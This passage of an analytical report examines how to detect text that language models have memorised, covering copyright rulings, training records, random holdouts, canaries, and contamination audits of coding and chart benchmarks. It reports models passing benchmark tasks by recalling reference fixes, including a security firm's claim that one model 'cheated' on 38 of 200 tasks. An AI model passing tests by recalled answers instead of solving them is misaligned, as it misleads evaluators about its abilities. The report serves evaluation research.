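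How damaging such a record would be depends on whether memorised text inside a model counts as a copy. Two courts disagreed on this in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the one in the chatbot's reply. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is much the same reasoning researchers use to exclude predictable text. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining does not cover such memorisation.

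In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued in the English High Court that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because its parameters did not store Getty's photographs.

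The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had evidence that particular works could be recovered from the model, while the English court proceeded on the basis that the model in its case stored none. A test showing that a model can reproduce a particular work would be strong evidence under the German reasoning and might also distinguish a future English case from Getty's. Both rulings were first-instance decisions and were open to appeal.

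Declining to test offers developers only limited protection. The lyrics in the Munich case came from ordinary use of the chatbot, and the *New York Times* included examples in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Anyone can test a model whose parameters are public. A developer's own results could help its defence, since Llama models appear to have memorised far less of most books than of a few famous ones. But a company's lawyers cannot know in advance whether the results will help, which may be enough for them to advise against testing.

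### Revealing the training data

An accurate public detector would also reveal part of the training data. Someone could paste in a page from each of a thousand books and note which ones it flagged. A model can hardly memorise a text unless at least parts of it were in the training data, so every correct flag would identify a page that was at least partly included. An unflagged page would reveal little, because most training text is not memorised.

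Companies give reasons for keeping their training data private. Google, for example, told the index's researchers that detailed reporting could make it easier to attack a model by planting harmful text in its data, and could expose private information. Nobody appears to have given these as reasons for not building a detector, but the same concerns would apply to a detector that anyone could query.

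Confidentiality is a reason to restrict who can use a detector, but a weak reason for having no results, because it does not apply to internal testing or summary figures. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues designed, the developer runs the search on its own machines and passes only numerical scores for the test questions to an outside group, which publishes averages. Almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share scores for individual questions as long as these did not identify the questions or the matching text, and one was willing to share the matching text as well.

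### What the law requires

Disclosure laws encourage developers to be more open, but so far they concern what goes into a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The official template covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets and the web domains from which the provider took most text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is one such summary, dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU. Its account of the data also covers later releases of the same model.

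California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material.

Neither law requires a developer to test what its model has memorised, or to measure how much the training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. When a summary lists a web domain, an author still cannot tell whether the model can recite her article, and an evaluator cannot tell whether a particular question was on the site. The closest thing to a requirement is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to guard against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. A developer could keep this promise with an output filter, but the filter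 would not correct test scores inflated by memorisation.

Signatories of the code scored slightly higher than other companies on Wan and colleagues' index. Most of the difference came from subjects such as usage policies, so the higher scores are not evidence that the code has made companies more open about their training data.

### The objection that memorisation is too rare

Some would say that developers are right not to test for memorisation. Stout argues that copying from training data is rare, that it mostly affects repeated or formulaic text, and that researchers usually need contrived prompts to bring it out. He reports that in recent tests, leading models continued a training passage word for word in about 1% to 4% of cases. He adds that newer models often copy less than earlier ones, and that cleaner training data with fewer duplicates can offset the greater risk of copying in larger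 models. He is criticising privacy law that treats a model as a database of personal records, but his argument also suggests that routine testing is not worthwhile, because it would nearly always find nothing.

Part of this reasoning is right. When Barmina and colleagues gave models everyday sentences, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained long copied passages. If memorised prompts are rare, even a fairly good detector will raise mostly false alarms, so warning people about every suspicious prompt would mostly annoy them.

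But one of Stout's figures is misleading. He cites the 2020 study of GPT-2 by Carlini and colleagues as finding 604 memorised texts in more than 600,000 outputs, a rate of 0.1%. The researchers checked only 1,800 outputs, which they had selected as promising candidates, and confirmed that 604 of them, about a third, were memorised. The number of memorised texts in the rest is unknown.

A more basic problem is that all these rates measure what models write, while a detector for prompts has to check what people paste in. People paste famous passages, standard contracts and published exam questions, which are much more likely than an average web page to occur many times in the training data. The search for MMLU questions by Xu and colleagues suggests that a model may have been trained on far more than 4% of the questions in a benchmark that has been online for years.

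Low rates of copying also exclude cases where memorised text affects an answer without appearing in it, as when a model replies "3/4" to the altered problem about the ants.

The rarity of memorised content is therefore a good reason not to interrupt ordinary users until false alarms become much less common. But it is a weak objection to checking, once for each new model, the few dozen benchmarks on which the developer reports results. The memorised share of those benchmarks may be large, the list of texts is short, and a single wrong score can mislead everyone who compares the models.

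## How training and model design would have to change

Developers lack reliably labelled texts for building and testing detectors. They need texts that the model can recall because it was trained on them, and similar texts that it was not trained on. Most researchers have inferred these labels from publication dates or from the model's confidence. A developer could create reliable labels, but only by planning for them before training starts.

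### Training records

A useful record would have an entry for every time a text enters training, with these details:

- the exact text after cleaning, and an identifier that it shares with its near copies and translations
- the training stage, the step and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the model
- for reinforcement learning, the prompt, the model's answers, their scores and whether they led to an update.

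The shared identifier matters because copies can be scattered across datasets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model by giving it the first half of 965 documents from the last part of its training data. Most continuations differed from the originals, but one, for an Estonian medical text, partly matched. The paper found that text three times in the Estonian data, twice in a collection of paired translations, and again in translated versions in other languages. Counting copies only in the Estonian data would have missed most of this exposure.

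Dai and colleagues found that some prompts in reinforcement learning never lead to an update, so a list of prompts is not enough to record what the model trained on. The record must also include the model's own answers, because the model trains on them.

AI2, the non-profit developer of the OLMo models, published the training data for OLMo 2 1B and the random seed that fixes its order. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues used these to reconstruct the exact sequence of a 50-billion-token training stage and rerun it with chosen documents inserted. Few other models have records that would allow this.

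### Random holdout

In a random holdout, the developer pairs similar documents before training and flips a coin to decide which document in each pair goes into the training data and which stays out. The choice is therefore independent of date, topic and style, so any consistent difference in how the model responds to the two groups must come from training. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, liken this design to a randomised medical trial, and the usual comparison of older with newer texts to an observational study.

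Banaei and colleagues paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty from the same source. AI2's released model served as the control, because its training was the same apart from the insertions, which replaced 0.135% of the tokens. If $\tau(d)$ is the average log-probability per token of document $d$ in the new model minus that in the control, the effect of training on a document is

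$$\hat\tau=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}})-\tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big].$$

For 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, inserting a document once had an effect of 0.0221, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, comparing the two models identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

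The held-out partners were essential. arXiv papers kept out of training still gained 0.0421, because the model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. Papers inserted into the training data gained only 0.0232 more than that. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 held-out papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

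Even and colleagues call such side effects interference, and point out that random assignment within a single training run does not remove them. Wei and colleagues found little interference when they trained separate models on only the copyright, privacy or test-question insertions. The two results are compatible, since Wei and colleagues looked for effects between different kinds of text, whereas the arXiv papers affected other arXiv papers.

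Any processing that treats the two groups differently can undo the randomisation. For example, Wang and colleagues note that adding "The quick brown fox jumps" to the start of every training document would let a detector succeed without using the model. Banaei and colleagues had a similar problem when they inserted papers in one file format and kept the partners in another. Their control model, which had trained on neither group, could distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.84. A developer should therefore clean and deduplicate all the documents together before randomly assigning them to groups.

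### From exposure to memory

A holdout labels texts only as present or absent. To get labels for memorisation, the developer also has to randomise the number of copies of each inserted passage. The developer could then test which passages the model recalls, which would provide memorised passages, passages that were present but not memorised, and comparable passages that were absent. Wei and colleagues randomised the number of copies in this way, and their insertions took up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and did not reduce the models' general ability. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) runs many experiments with inserted data in a single pre-training run, which avoids a separate run for each.

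Banaei and colleagues found that detection improves with repetition. At a false positive rate of 1%, they identified 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These rates are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher counts.

Developers also have to measure the labels again after each training stage. Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect survived. But the correlation between the effects on individual pairs before and after post-training was only 0.32, so different documents often had the strongest traces afterwards. A detector tuned on a pre-trained model may therefore fail on the chatbot made from it.

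### Canaries and exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted canaries, or unique strings, in training data. These were sentences such as "The random number is 281265017", with nine digits chosen at random. Nobody could predict the digits without having seen them, so a memorised canary can't be confused with text that is simply predictable.

To measure memory of a canary, the researchers ranked all the strings they could have planted by the probability the model gave them. If $R$ is the set of candidates and $s$ is the planted string, then

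$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s).$$

Nine digits give $10^9$ candidates, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. The planted string, or canary, ranked first, and $\log_2 1=0$, so its exposure was about 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been about 19.9, and at rank 500 million, halfway down the list, it would have been 1. The second-ranked candidate differed from the canary by one digit, and the model gave it about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. When there are too many candidates to rank, a random sample of them gives an estimate of the exposure.

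Exposure also has a known false positive rate. If the developer picks a string at random and leaves it out of training, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of 10 or more is about one in a thousand. This holds only if the choice was random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) lists random canaries as one of three sound ways to prove that a model trained on particular data.

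The method has been practical for a commercial product since 2018. *The Secret Sharer* planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, without reducing its accuracy. Canaries that occurred once in about a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Those planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, far too low for the researchers to extract them.

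Canaries alone are less suitable for training a detector, because they do not resemble the passages people paste. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a small model on repeated children's stories and repeated strings of random tokens. Removing the memory of the stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the memory of the random strings, which suggests that the model stores ordinary prose differently. A probe trained only on canaries might therefore miss a memorised speech. A developer would need both canaries and randomly inserted natural passages.

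### Palimpsestic tests

A trained model retains a faint trace of the order of its training data. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, explains that the probability a model assigns to a text peaks soon after the model trains on it and then declines as training continues, so later texts tend to keep a larger increase in probability. The term "palimpsestic" comes from palimpsests, reused manuscripts on which older writing remains visible under newer writing.

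Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test of whether one model derives from another. For a sample of training texts $x^i$, with positions $t_i$ in the training order, they calculate

$$\phi=\rho\!\left(\log\frac{p(x^i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^i)},\;t_i\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from an unrelated model and corrects for how predictable each text is. If the developer shuffled the data, a model with no connection to that training run should show no correlation.

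The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The evidence grows roughly with $\rho\sqrt n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $n$ is the number of texts. For a correlation of 0.01, this product is 1 with 10,000 texts, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 10 with a million texts, which is overwhelming evidence. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

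The test can check whether a developer's records match the model it released, though it cannot judge a single passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one Pythia model, documented as trained on deduplicated data, had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates. Anyone who used its documentation to count copies would have got the wrong numbers.

A developer has to record the position of each sampled text and confirm that the order was random within each stage. It also needs a reference model, preferably one trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could publish only part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

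The learning rate affects how well the test works. In the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted early had a strong initial effect but lost at least 79% of it by the end, while late ones started with a weak effect and kept most of it. The final effects were almost equal, so the order of the documents would leave only a weak trace after such a stage. Potts adds that the test seems unable, at any practical scale, to detect that a model was trained on another model's outputs.

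### Setting neurons aside for memory

Records and holdouts leave the model unchanged. A developer could also read signals the model already produces, or design the model so that memorised content is easier to find. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | Purpose tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-tied dropout | ResNet-9, a small image classifier | 1 to 9 points of accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Removal |
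| Memorization Sinks | Language model with 1.7 billion parameters | Neurons set aside and switched off after training, plus an identifier for every text | Removal |
| Linear probe on activations | 1 billion parameters for memorised tokens, 7 billion for membership | Almost no computation and no change to the model | Detection |
| Routing signals | Language models that use about 1 to 4 billion parameters per token | No change to the model, but extra fine-tuned copies to train the classifier | Detection of fine-tuning data |

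*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) introduced example-tied dropout. In this method, some neurons in each layer are active for every training example, and each example also has a few neurons of its own that are active only when the model trains on it. The shared neurons should learn what the examples have in common, and the example-specific neurons should learn what is peculiar to each one. After training, the developer switches off the example-specific neurons.

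The researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, switching off the example-specific neurons reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Many of the correctly labelled images that the model then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so it had probably memorised those too.

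The same paper did test a detector, but on ordinarily trained classifiers. The detector counted how many neurons the researchers had to switch off to change the model's answer for an image. The average was 5.1 for mislabelled images and 15.7 for others, and the count identified mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.89. Searching for these neurons takes many runs of the model, so doing it for every token of a prompt would be slow.

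Memorization Sinks adapt the idea to language models. With the settings in the main small-scale experiment, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have 700 that are always active and 300 called sinks. Each training text would switch on its own selection of 90 sinks, which is the same for every copy of the text. In the shared neurons, training on other texts reinforces general knowledge but keeps overwriting the memory of any one text. That memory survives in the sinks because they are active less often.

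Ghosal and colleagues first tried a simpler method, in which repeated texts could change only the set-aside neurons and other texts could change only the rest. The model learned less, and removing the set-aside neurons damaged it further. Sinks avoided most of this damage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, predicted new text about as well without its sinks as an ordinarily trained model did. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new texts, so a substantial part of the memory could remain elsewhere.

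Ghosal and colleagues did not use sinks to detect anything, but a detector could compare the model's loss on a prompt with the sinks off and on:

$$s(x)=L_{\text{off}}(x)-L_{\text{on}}(x).$$

Predictable text should have a low loss with the sinks on or off and so score near zero, which would distinguish it from memorised text in a way that ordinary loss cannot. But it is hard to choose which sinks to switch on, because a pasted passage comes without its identifier. Looking up the identifier in an index of the training data would require finding the text there first. Switching on all the sinks would put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

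The method also depends on repeated texts having the correct identifiers. It still worked when 10% had the wrong one, but much less well at 50%. Near copies with different identifiers would probably cause the same problem.

### Signals available while the model processes a prompt

A linear probe does not require redesigning the model. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a developer could run a probe like Slonski's on every prompt. But developers lack trustworthy labels for training such a probe on a large model. Inserting passages at random into the model's training data would provide these labels, and developers could set some of the passages aside to test the probe.

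Mixture-of-experts models produce another signal. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's activations by a table of weights to score each expert, then picks the experts with the highest scores. If training on a text changes the activations, it may also change which experts the router picks.

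Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, tested whether the routing of text to experts reveals which texts a model was fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned three open models separately on scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles, and recorded how much of each text went to each expert. They then trained a classifier on these records and about a dozen scores based on the model's output, using other fine-tuned copies of the same model. For OLMoE on scientific papers, the output scores alone identified 86.9% of the fine-tuning texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding the routing records raised this to 95.3%. The improvement across the nine combinations of model and data ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

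These high rates apply to fine-tuning data, which leaves a much stronger trace than a page seen once in pre-training. Tan and colleagues also averaged the routing over each text, so their classifier cannot show which part of a prompt is memorised. Routing could supplement a detector's other signals, but nobody has yet shown that it separates memorised text from merely familiar text.

### Using a flag before answering

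A system that flags part of a prompt could check the answer before the user sees it:

1. Find the remembered version, either by asking the model to continue from the opening or by searching an index of the training data.
2. Compare it with the prompt and list the differences.
3. Give the model this list and tell it to answer the question as written.
4. If the new answer differs from the first, check both or warn the user.

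No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure. The closest evidence comes from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who added a general warning to their altered puzzles and found that it helped only a little. Pointing out the changed detail might work better, but a model that recalls the original incorrectly could invent a difference. An index would be more reliable where one exists.

More false alarms would be acceptable here than in a warning shown to users. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, answering all 585 flagged ones again would add about 6% to the computation if each answer took the same amount, and most users would notice only a delay. A model with sinks could instead answer once with them and once without, and a disagreement could be taken as a sign that memory had affected the answer. Ghosal and colleagues did not try this either.

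### The privacy cost

A public detector could reveal training data, and so can the signals it uses. Companies may keep routing records to balance load across their machines or find faults, and may share them with customers or auditors. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, an attacker who saw these records and the token probabilities could identify private fine-tuning data without access to the model's parameters or activations.

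Simple precautions did not stop the leak. When the router was kept fixed during fine-tuning, the improvement was still 9.0 points, because the activations feeding into the router had changed. Reporting only which experts the router chose, without their scores, still revealed membership. Adding noise reduced the leak only by making the records less accurate and less useful for monitoring. Access controls are therefore a better protection than altering the records. They are also a better protection for a probe's scores, which are designed to reveal memory directly.

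The training records and held-out documents need protection. The records contain any personal data that was in the training set, and held-out documents, if published, can no longer serve as unseen text for later models that are trained on them.

A developer can keep all of these on its own servers and still use the flags to correct answers. Explaining a correction privately is harder, because the system has to disclose part of the remembered text. For example, it might tell a user that "three days" in the altered lion puzzle was originally "three years". That is harmless for a famous puzzle, but in a memorised medical record the changed detail could be a patient's diagnosis.

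## How evaluations would have to change

In 2026, two developers published full-scale checks of whether models had memorised the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model the description of a real bug and the code from before the repair. The model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. The original repair, or reference fix, is public, so a model may have trained on it.

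### Questioning a model about each task

In the audit behind OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the reference fix and the hidden tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to make GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply.
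3. After every turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the reply had added, and GPT-5 adapted its approach.
4. Whenever the judge found strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. Staff read the strong examples that appeared in the published report.

GPT-5 had access to the fix, so without the check for leaks, information that GPT-5 had just given a model could have looked like memorised content.

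All three models could reproduce the fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5 gave Gemini only the identifier "django__django-11099" and asked for the task and its fix. Gemini replied that Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. It then wrote out the fix, with the correct file and line numbers. Nobody could work out the bug from the identifier alone, although a programmer who knew about the bug could easily guess the fix.

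The other two published examples are less convincing. GPT-5's question to GPT-5.2 quoted most of the task's one-line description, and a programmer could have guessed much of the fix from that description. Claude Opus 4.5 recited several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from an earlier version of the software.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, or a false positive rate from tasks the models could not have seen. It did run the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model produced a complete fix word for word. This suggests that the procedure does not find strong contamination on every benchmark.

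Questioning can show that a model remembers a task, but not that the memory helped it to pass. Some separate evidence that memory can help comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not. According to the model's reasoning, Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes, so removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not have been enough.

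Engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

### Rating each solution for signs of memory

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a check of the solutions themselves. A Claude-based auditor compared each solution with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the model had reproduced it from memory. Signs of memorisation included distinctive comments and identical code where other approaches would have worked. The auditor was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for long comments copied word for word.

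Anthropic applied this to every attempt by every model on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. If any attempt by any model was suspicious, it removed the problem for all models and recalculated their scores. It repeated the calculation for cutoffs across the range from 0 to 1.

Before filtering, Mythos Preview led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual version. Filtering at a cutoff of 0.7 removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cutoff, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

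### What a sweep can and cannot test

A sweep tests whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff, but not whether the auditor can recognise memorised solutions. Suppose an older model solves 400 of 500 problems, and a newer model solves the same 400 and another 50, all of them from memory. The table shows how their scores change when a filter removes different problems.

| Problems removed | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
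|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 50 at random | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 50 that both models solved | 77.8% | 88.9% | 11.1 points |
| 25 of the 50 memorised problems | 84.2% | 89.5% | 5.3 points |
| All 50 memorised problems | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0 points |

If the auditor's ratings are unrelated to memory, every cutoff removes problems at random. The lead stays at about 10 points throughout the sweep, even though memory produced all of it. The lead can even grow if the auditor mostly flags easy problems, because both models' solutions to these closely resemble the reference fix.

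kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, published a simulation of a similar case. The newer model's extra solutions receive higher memorisation ratings than the rest, yet its lead hardly changes at any cutoff. However, the simulation filters each model by its own ratings, so a problem that the newer model memorised still counts against the older one. Anthropic removed such problems for every model. With that rule, the expected lead in the same simulation falls from 10 points to about 4.5 at a cutoff of 0.7, and to 2.7 at 0.5. The simulation therefore does not reveal an error in how Anthropic applied the filter. The objection still holds if the auditor's ratings are poor.

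The results for Mythos Preview suggest that the auditor found some problems the model had memorised. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and restored suspicious problems, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The lower rows of the table show the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems that the older models could not solve.

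How much of the lead came from memory depends on how many memorised solutions the auditor missed. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was about 65 tasks. Suppose the filter narrowed it by the full 3.5 points and removed only tasks that Mythos Preview had solved from memory. It would then have removed about 19 tasks. If the auditor caught every memorised solution, memory explains only those 19. If it caught only 30%, memory could explain all 65. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rates for them.

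Anthropic's other evidence does not depend on the auditor. The company says that Mythos Preview also improved on internal tests that were in no training data, though its contamination analysis gives no scores for them. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, the model scored 97.6%, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. A model that had only memorised more answers could not have improved so much on new problems.

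These results make it very unlikely that memory explains the whole lead, but they do not rule out some inflation. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 or so tasks in which OpenAI's engineers found serious faults. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but memory is another plausible explanation. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public results, puts the model a month or two ahead of the general trend on many benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, where it mentions possible memorisation.

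### Altered charts, an omitted test and a test without tools

Anthropic used three other approaches for tests where it could not compare code. CharXiv asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had removed the test's images from the training data, but a search found most of the questions still there, with their answers. Anthropic therefore altered 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed and the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

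Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, which is evidence against a large effect of memorised answers. But the altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect. It would be odd for three models from different developers to do better on questions just because they were unfamiliar. A model that had memorised the paper behind a chart could also use that knowledge on both versions.

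MMMU-Pro contains questions with images from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large share of its images in the training data, and could not easily write equally difficult variants for most questions. It left the result out of the system card. This avoids publishing a misleading score, but readers cannot compare the model with others on this benchmark.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. To estimate how many answers it remembered, Anthropic ran it without tools or extended reasoning, and it still got 24.0% right. Some of these answers came from long chains of deduction. Among replies of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

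That figure can be used to correct the score. If $S$ is the overall score and $m$ is the share of questions answered from memory, the score on the rest is

$$a=\frac{S-m}{1-m}.$$

With $S=0.869$ and $m=0.151$, the corrected score is 84.6%, only 2.3 points lower. The same amount of memorisation would affect a weaker model far more, lowering a score of 30% to 17.5%. The calculation assumes that the remembered questions are no harder than the others. The 15.1% may be too low, since a model may remember more answers once it starts searching, or too high, since some short correct replies may come from general knowledge. Running the model without tools on new questions of the same kind would show how many it can answer without having seen them.

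### What developers did next

Later reports suggest that developers are replacing old tests more often than correcting their scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives Mythos 5 a score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. For memorisation screening, it refers readers to the Mythos Preview analysis, which covered older models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) drops SWE-bench Verified and reports a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, without mentioning any screening for that result.

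Memorisation was still a problem. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks and judged that the model had cheated on 38, almost always by recalling the original fixes from its training data. The company reports that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this recall.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, shows how much a score can change when the test material is recent. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the older flaws had been in models' training data, so it built another version from 20 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, all from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

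The drop could also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of flaws. OpenAI notes that some of the recent flaws may not permit the kind of attack that the test requires, so a perfect score may be impossible. Testing a model whose training ended before either set became public would help separate difficulty from memory. Both sets would be new to the model, so any gap between its scores would reflect difficulty.

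### Testing the detector first

These attempts suggest a protocol that combines several checks, so that each compensates for weaknesses in the others. It should start by measuring the detector's errors on questions whose status the evaluator knows. To measure false positives, the evaluator can use tasks written after the model's training ended. If the detector flags 5% of solutions to these tasks, it will probably flag about 5% of original solutions elsewhere.

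Measuring how much a detector misses is harder, because it requires a model known to have memorised the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained on web text mixed with a chosen number of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. An evaluator could run an auditor on these models' solutions and count how many memorised ones it catches. A developer that randomly holds out part of a benchmark could do the same on its own model.

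The main expense is training extra models. The main weakness is that results from a small model may not apply to a large one. The extra models also need the same later training as the released model. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, further training on fresh data weakened the effect of contamination, and fine-tuning on MATH's training questions raised test scores in some cases and lowered them in others.

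The same applies to detection by questioning. An evaluator could give the questioner real and newly invented tasks without saying which are which. The share of invented tasks rated "strong" would be the false positive rate. A full audit of 500 tasks and three models takes up to 22,500 turns, each with a judge's rating, so adding 50 invented tasks would increase the number of turns by about a tenth.

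### Reporting scores with and without flagged questions

For each question, the developer should publish whether it found a match in the training data, how close the match was and whether the model could recall the answer. It should then report the score on all questions, on the flagged ones and on the rest. Few developers publish even an overall figure for overlap. With results for individual questions, outsiders could compare two models on the questions that neither had memorised.

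The search takes little effort but is incomplete. A search for images, for example, can miss text, as happened with CharXiv. Even a flagged solution may not depend on memory. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference fix and copied parts of it.

The clean score can mislead if the flagged questions are unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model solves 90% of 100 flagged questions and 70% of 400 clean ones. Its overall score is 74%, four points above its clean score, and the difference looks like the effect of memory. But if the flagged questions come from older and easier exams, the model might have solved 90% of them anyway. Testing a second model that trained on none of the questions could show how difficult each group is, though such models are hard to find.

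Faulty tasks can help detect memorisation. If a task's tests require details that the task doesn't state, a model that passes has probably either guessed those details correctly or remembered them. Evaluators usually try to remove such tasks, but they could instead keep them in a separate group and report how many each model passes.

### Altered variants as a correction

Experiments with altered puzzles have shown that models often give the old answer. To correct a score, an evaluator needs to know how much easier the original questions are because the model remembers them. Let $O$ be a model's accuracy on the originals and $A$ its accuracy on the altered versions. A control model that has not seen the originals shows whether the two sets are equally difficult. The estimated effect of memory is

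$$(O-A)_{\text{model}}-(O-A)_{\text{control}}.$$

If the model scores 90% and 84% while the control scores 60% and 58%, the estimate is $6-2=4$ points. People who have never seen the questions could also serve as the control.

The difference between a model's scores on original and altered questions can overstate how much memorisation inflates the published score. A model that remembers a question may do better on the original and also give the old answer to the altered version. Both effects widen the difference, but only the first raises the published score. New questions on the same subject would avoid this problem.

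Small samples are another weakness. If a model gets about 90% right on two separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between its scores is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. Pairing each original question with an altered version reduces this uncertainty, but 100 pairs can still miss an effect of a few points. Writing more pairs by hand takes a lot of work, and may not be possible for many MMMU-Pro questions. Programs can easily generate variants of arithmetic and logic puzzles.

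### Private and newly written tests

The most reliable way to prevent memorisation is to use questions that the model cannot have been trained on. The tests in the table come from the system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and the announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Why its questions should be unfamiliar | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RiemannBench | The company Surge AI keeps its 25 research-level mathematics problems private | One problem is worth 4% of the score |
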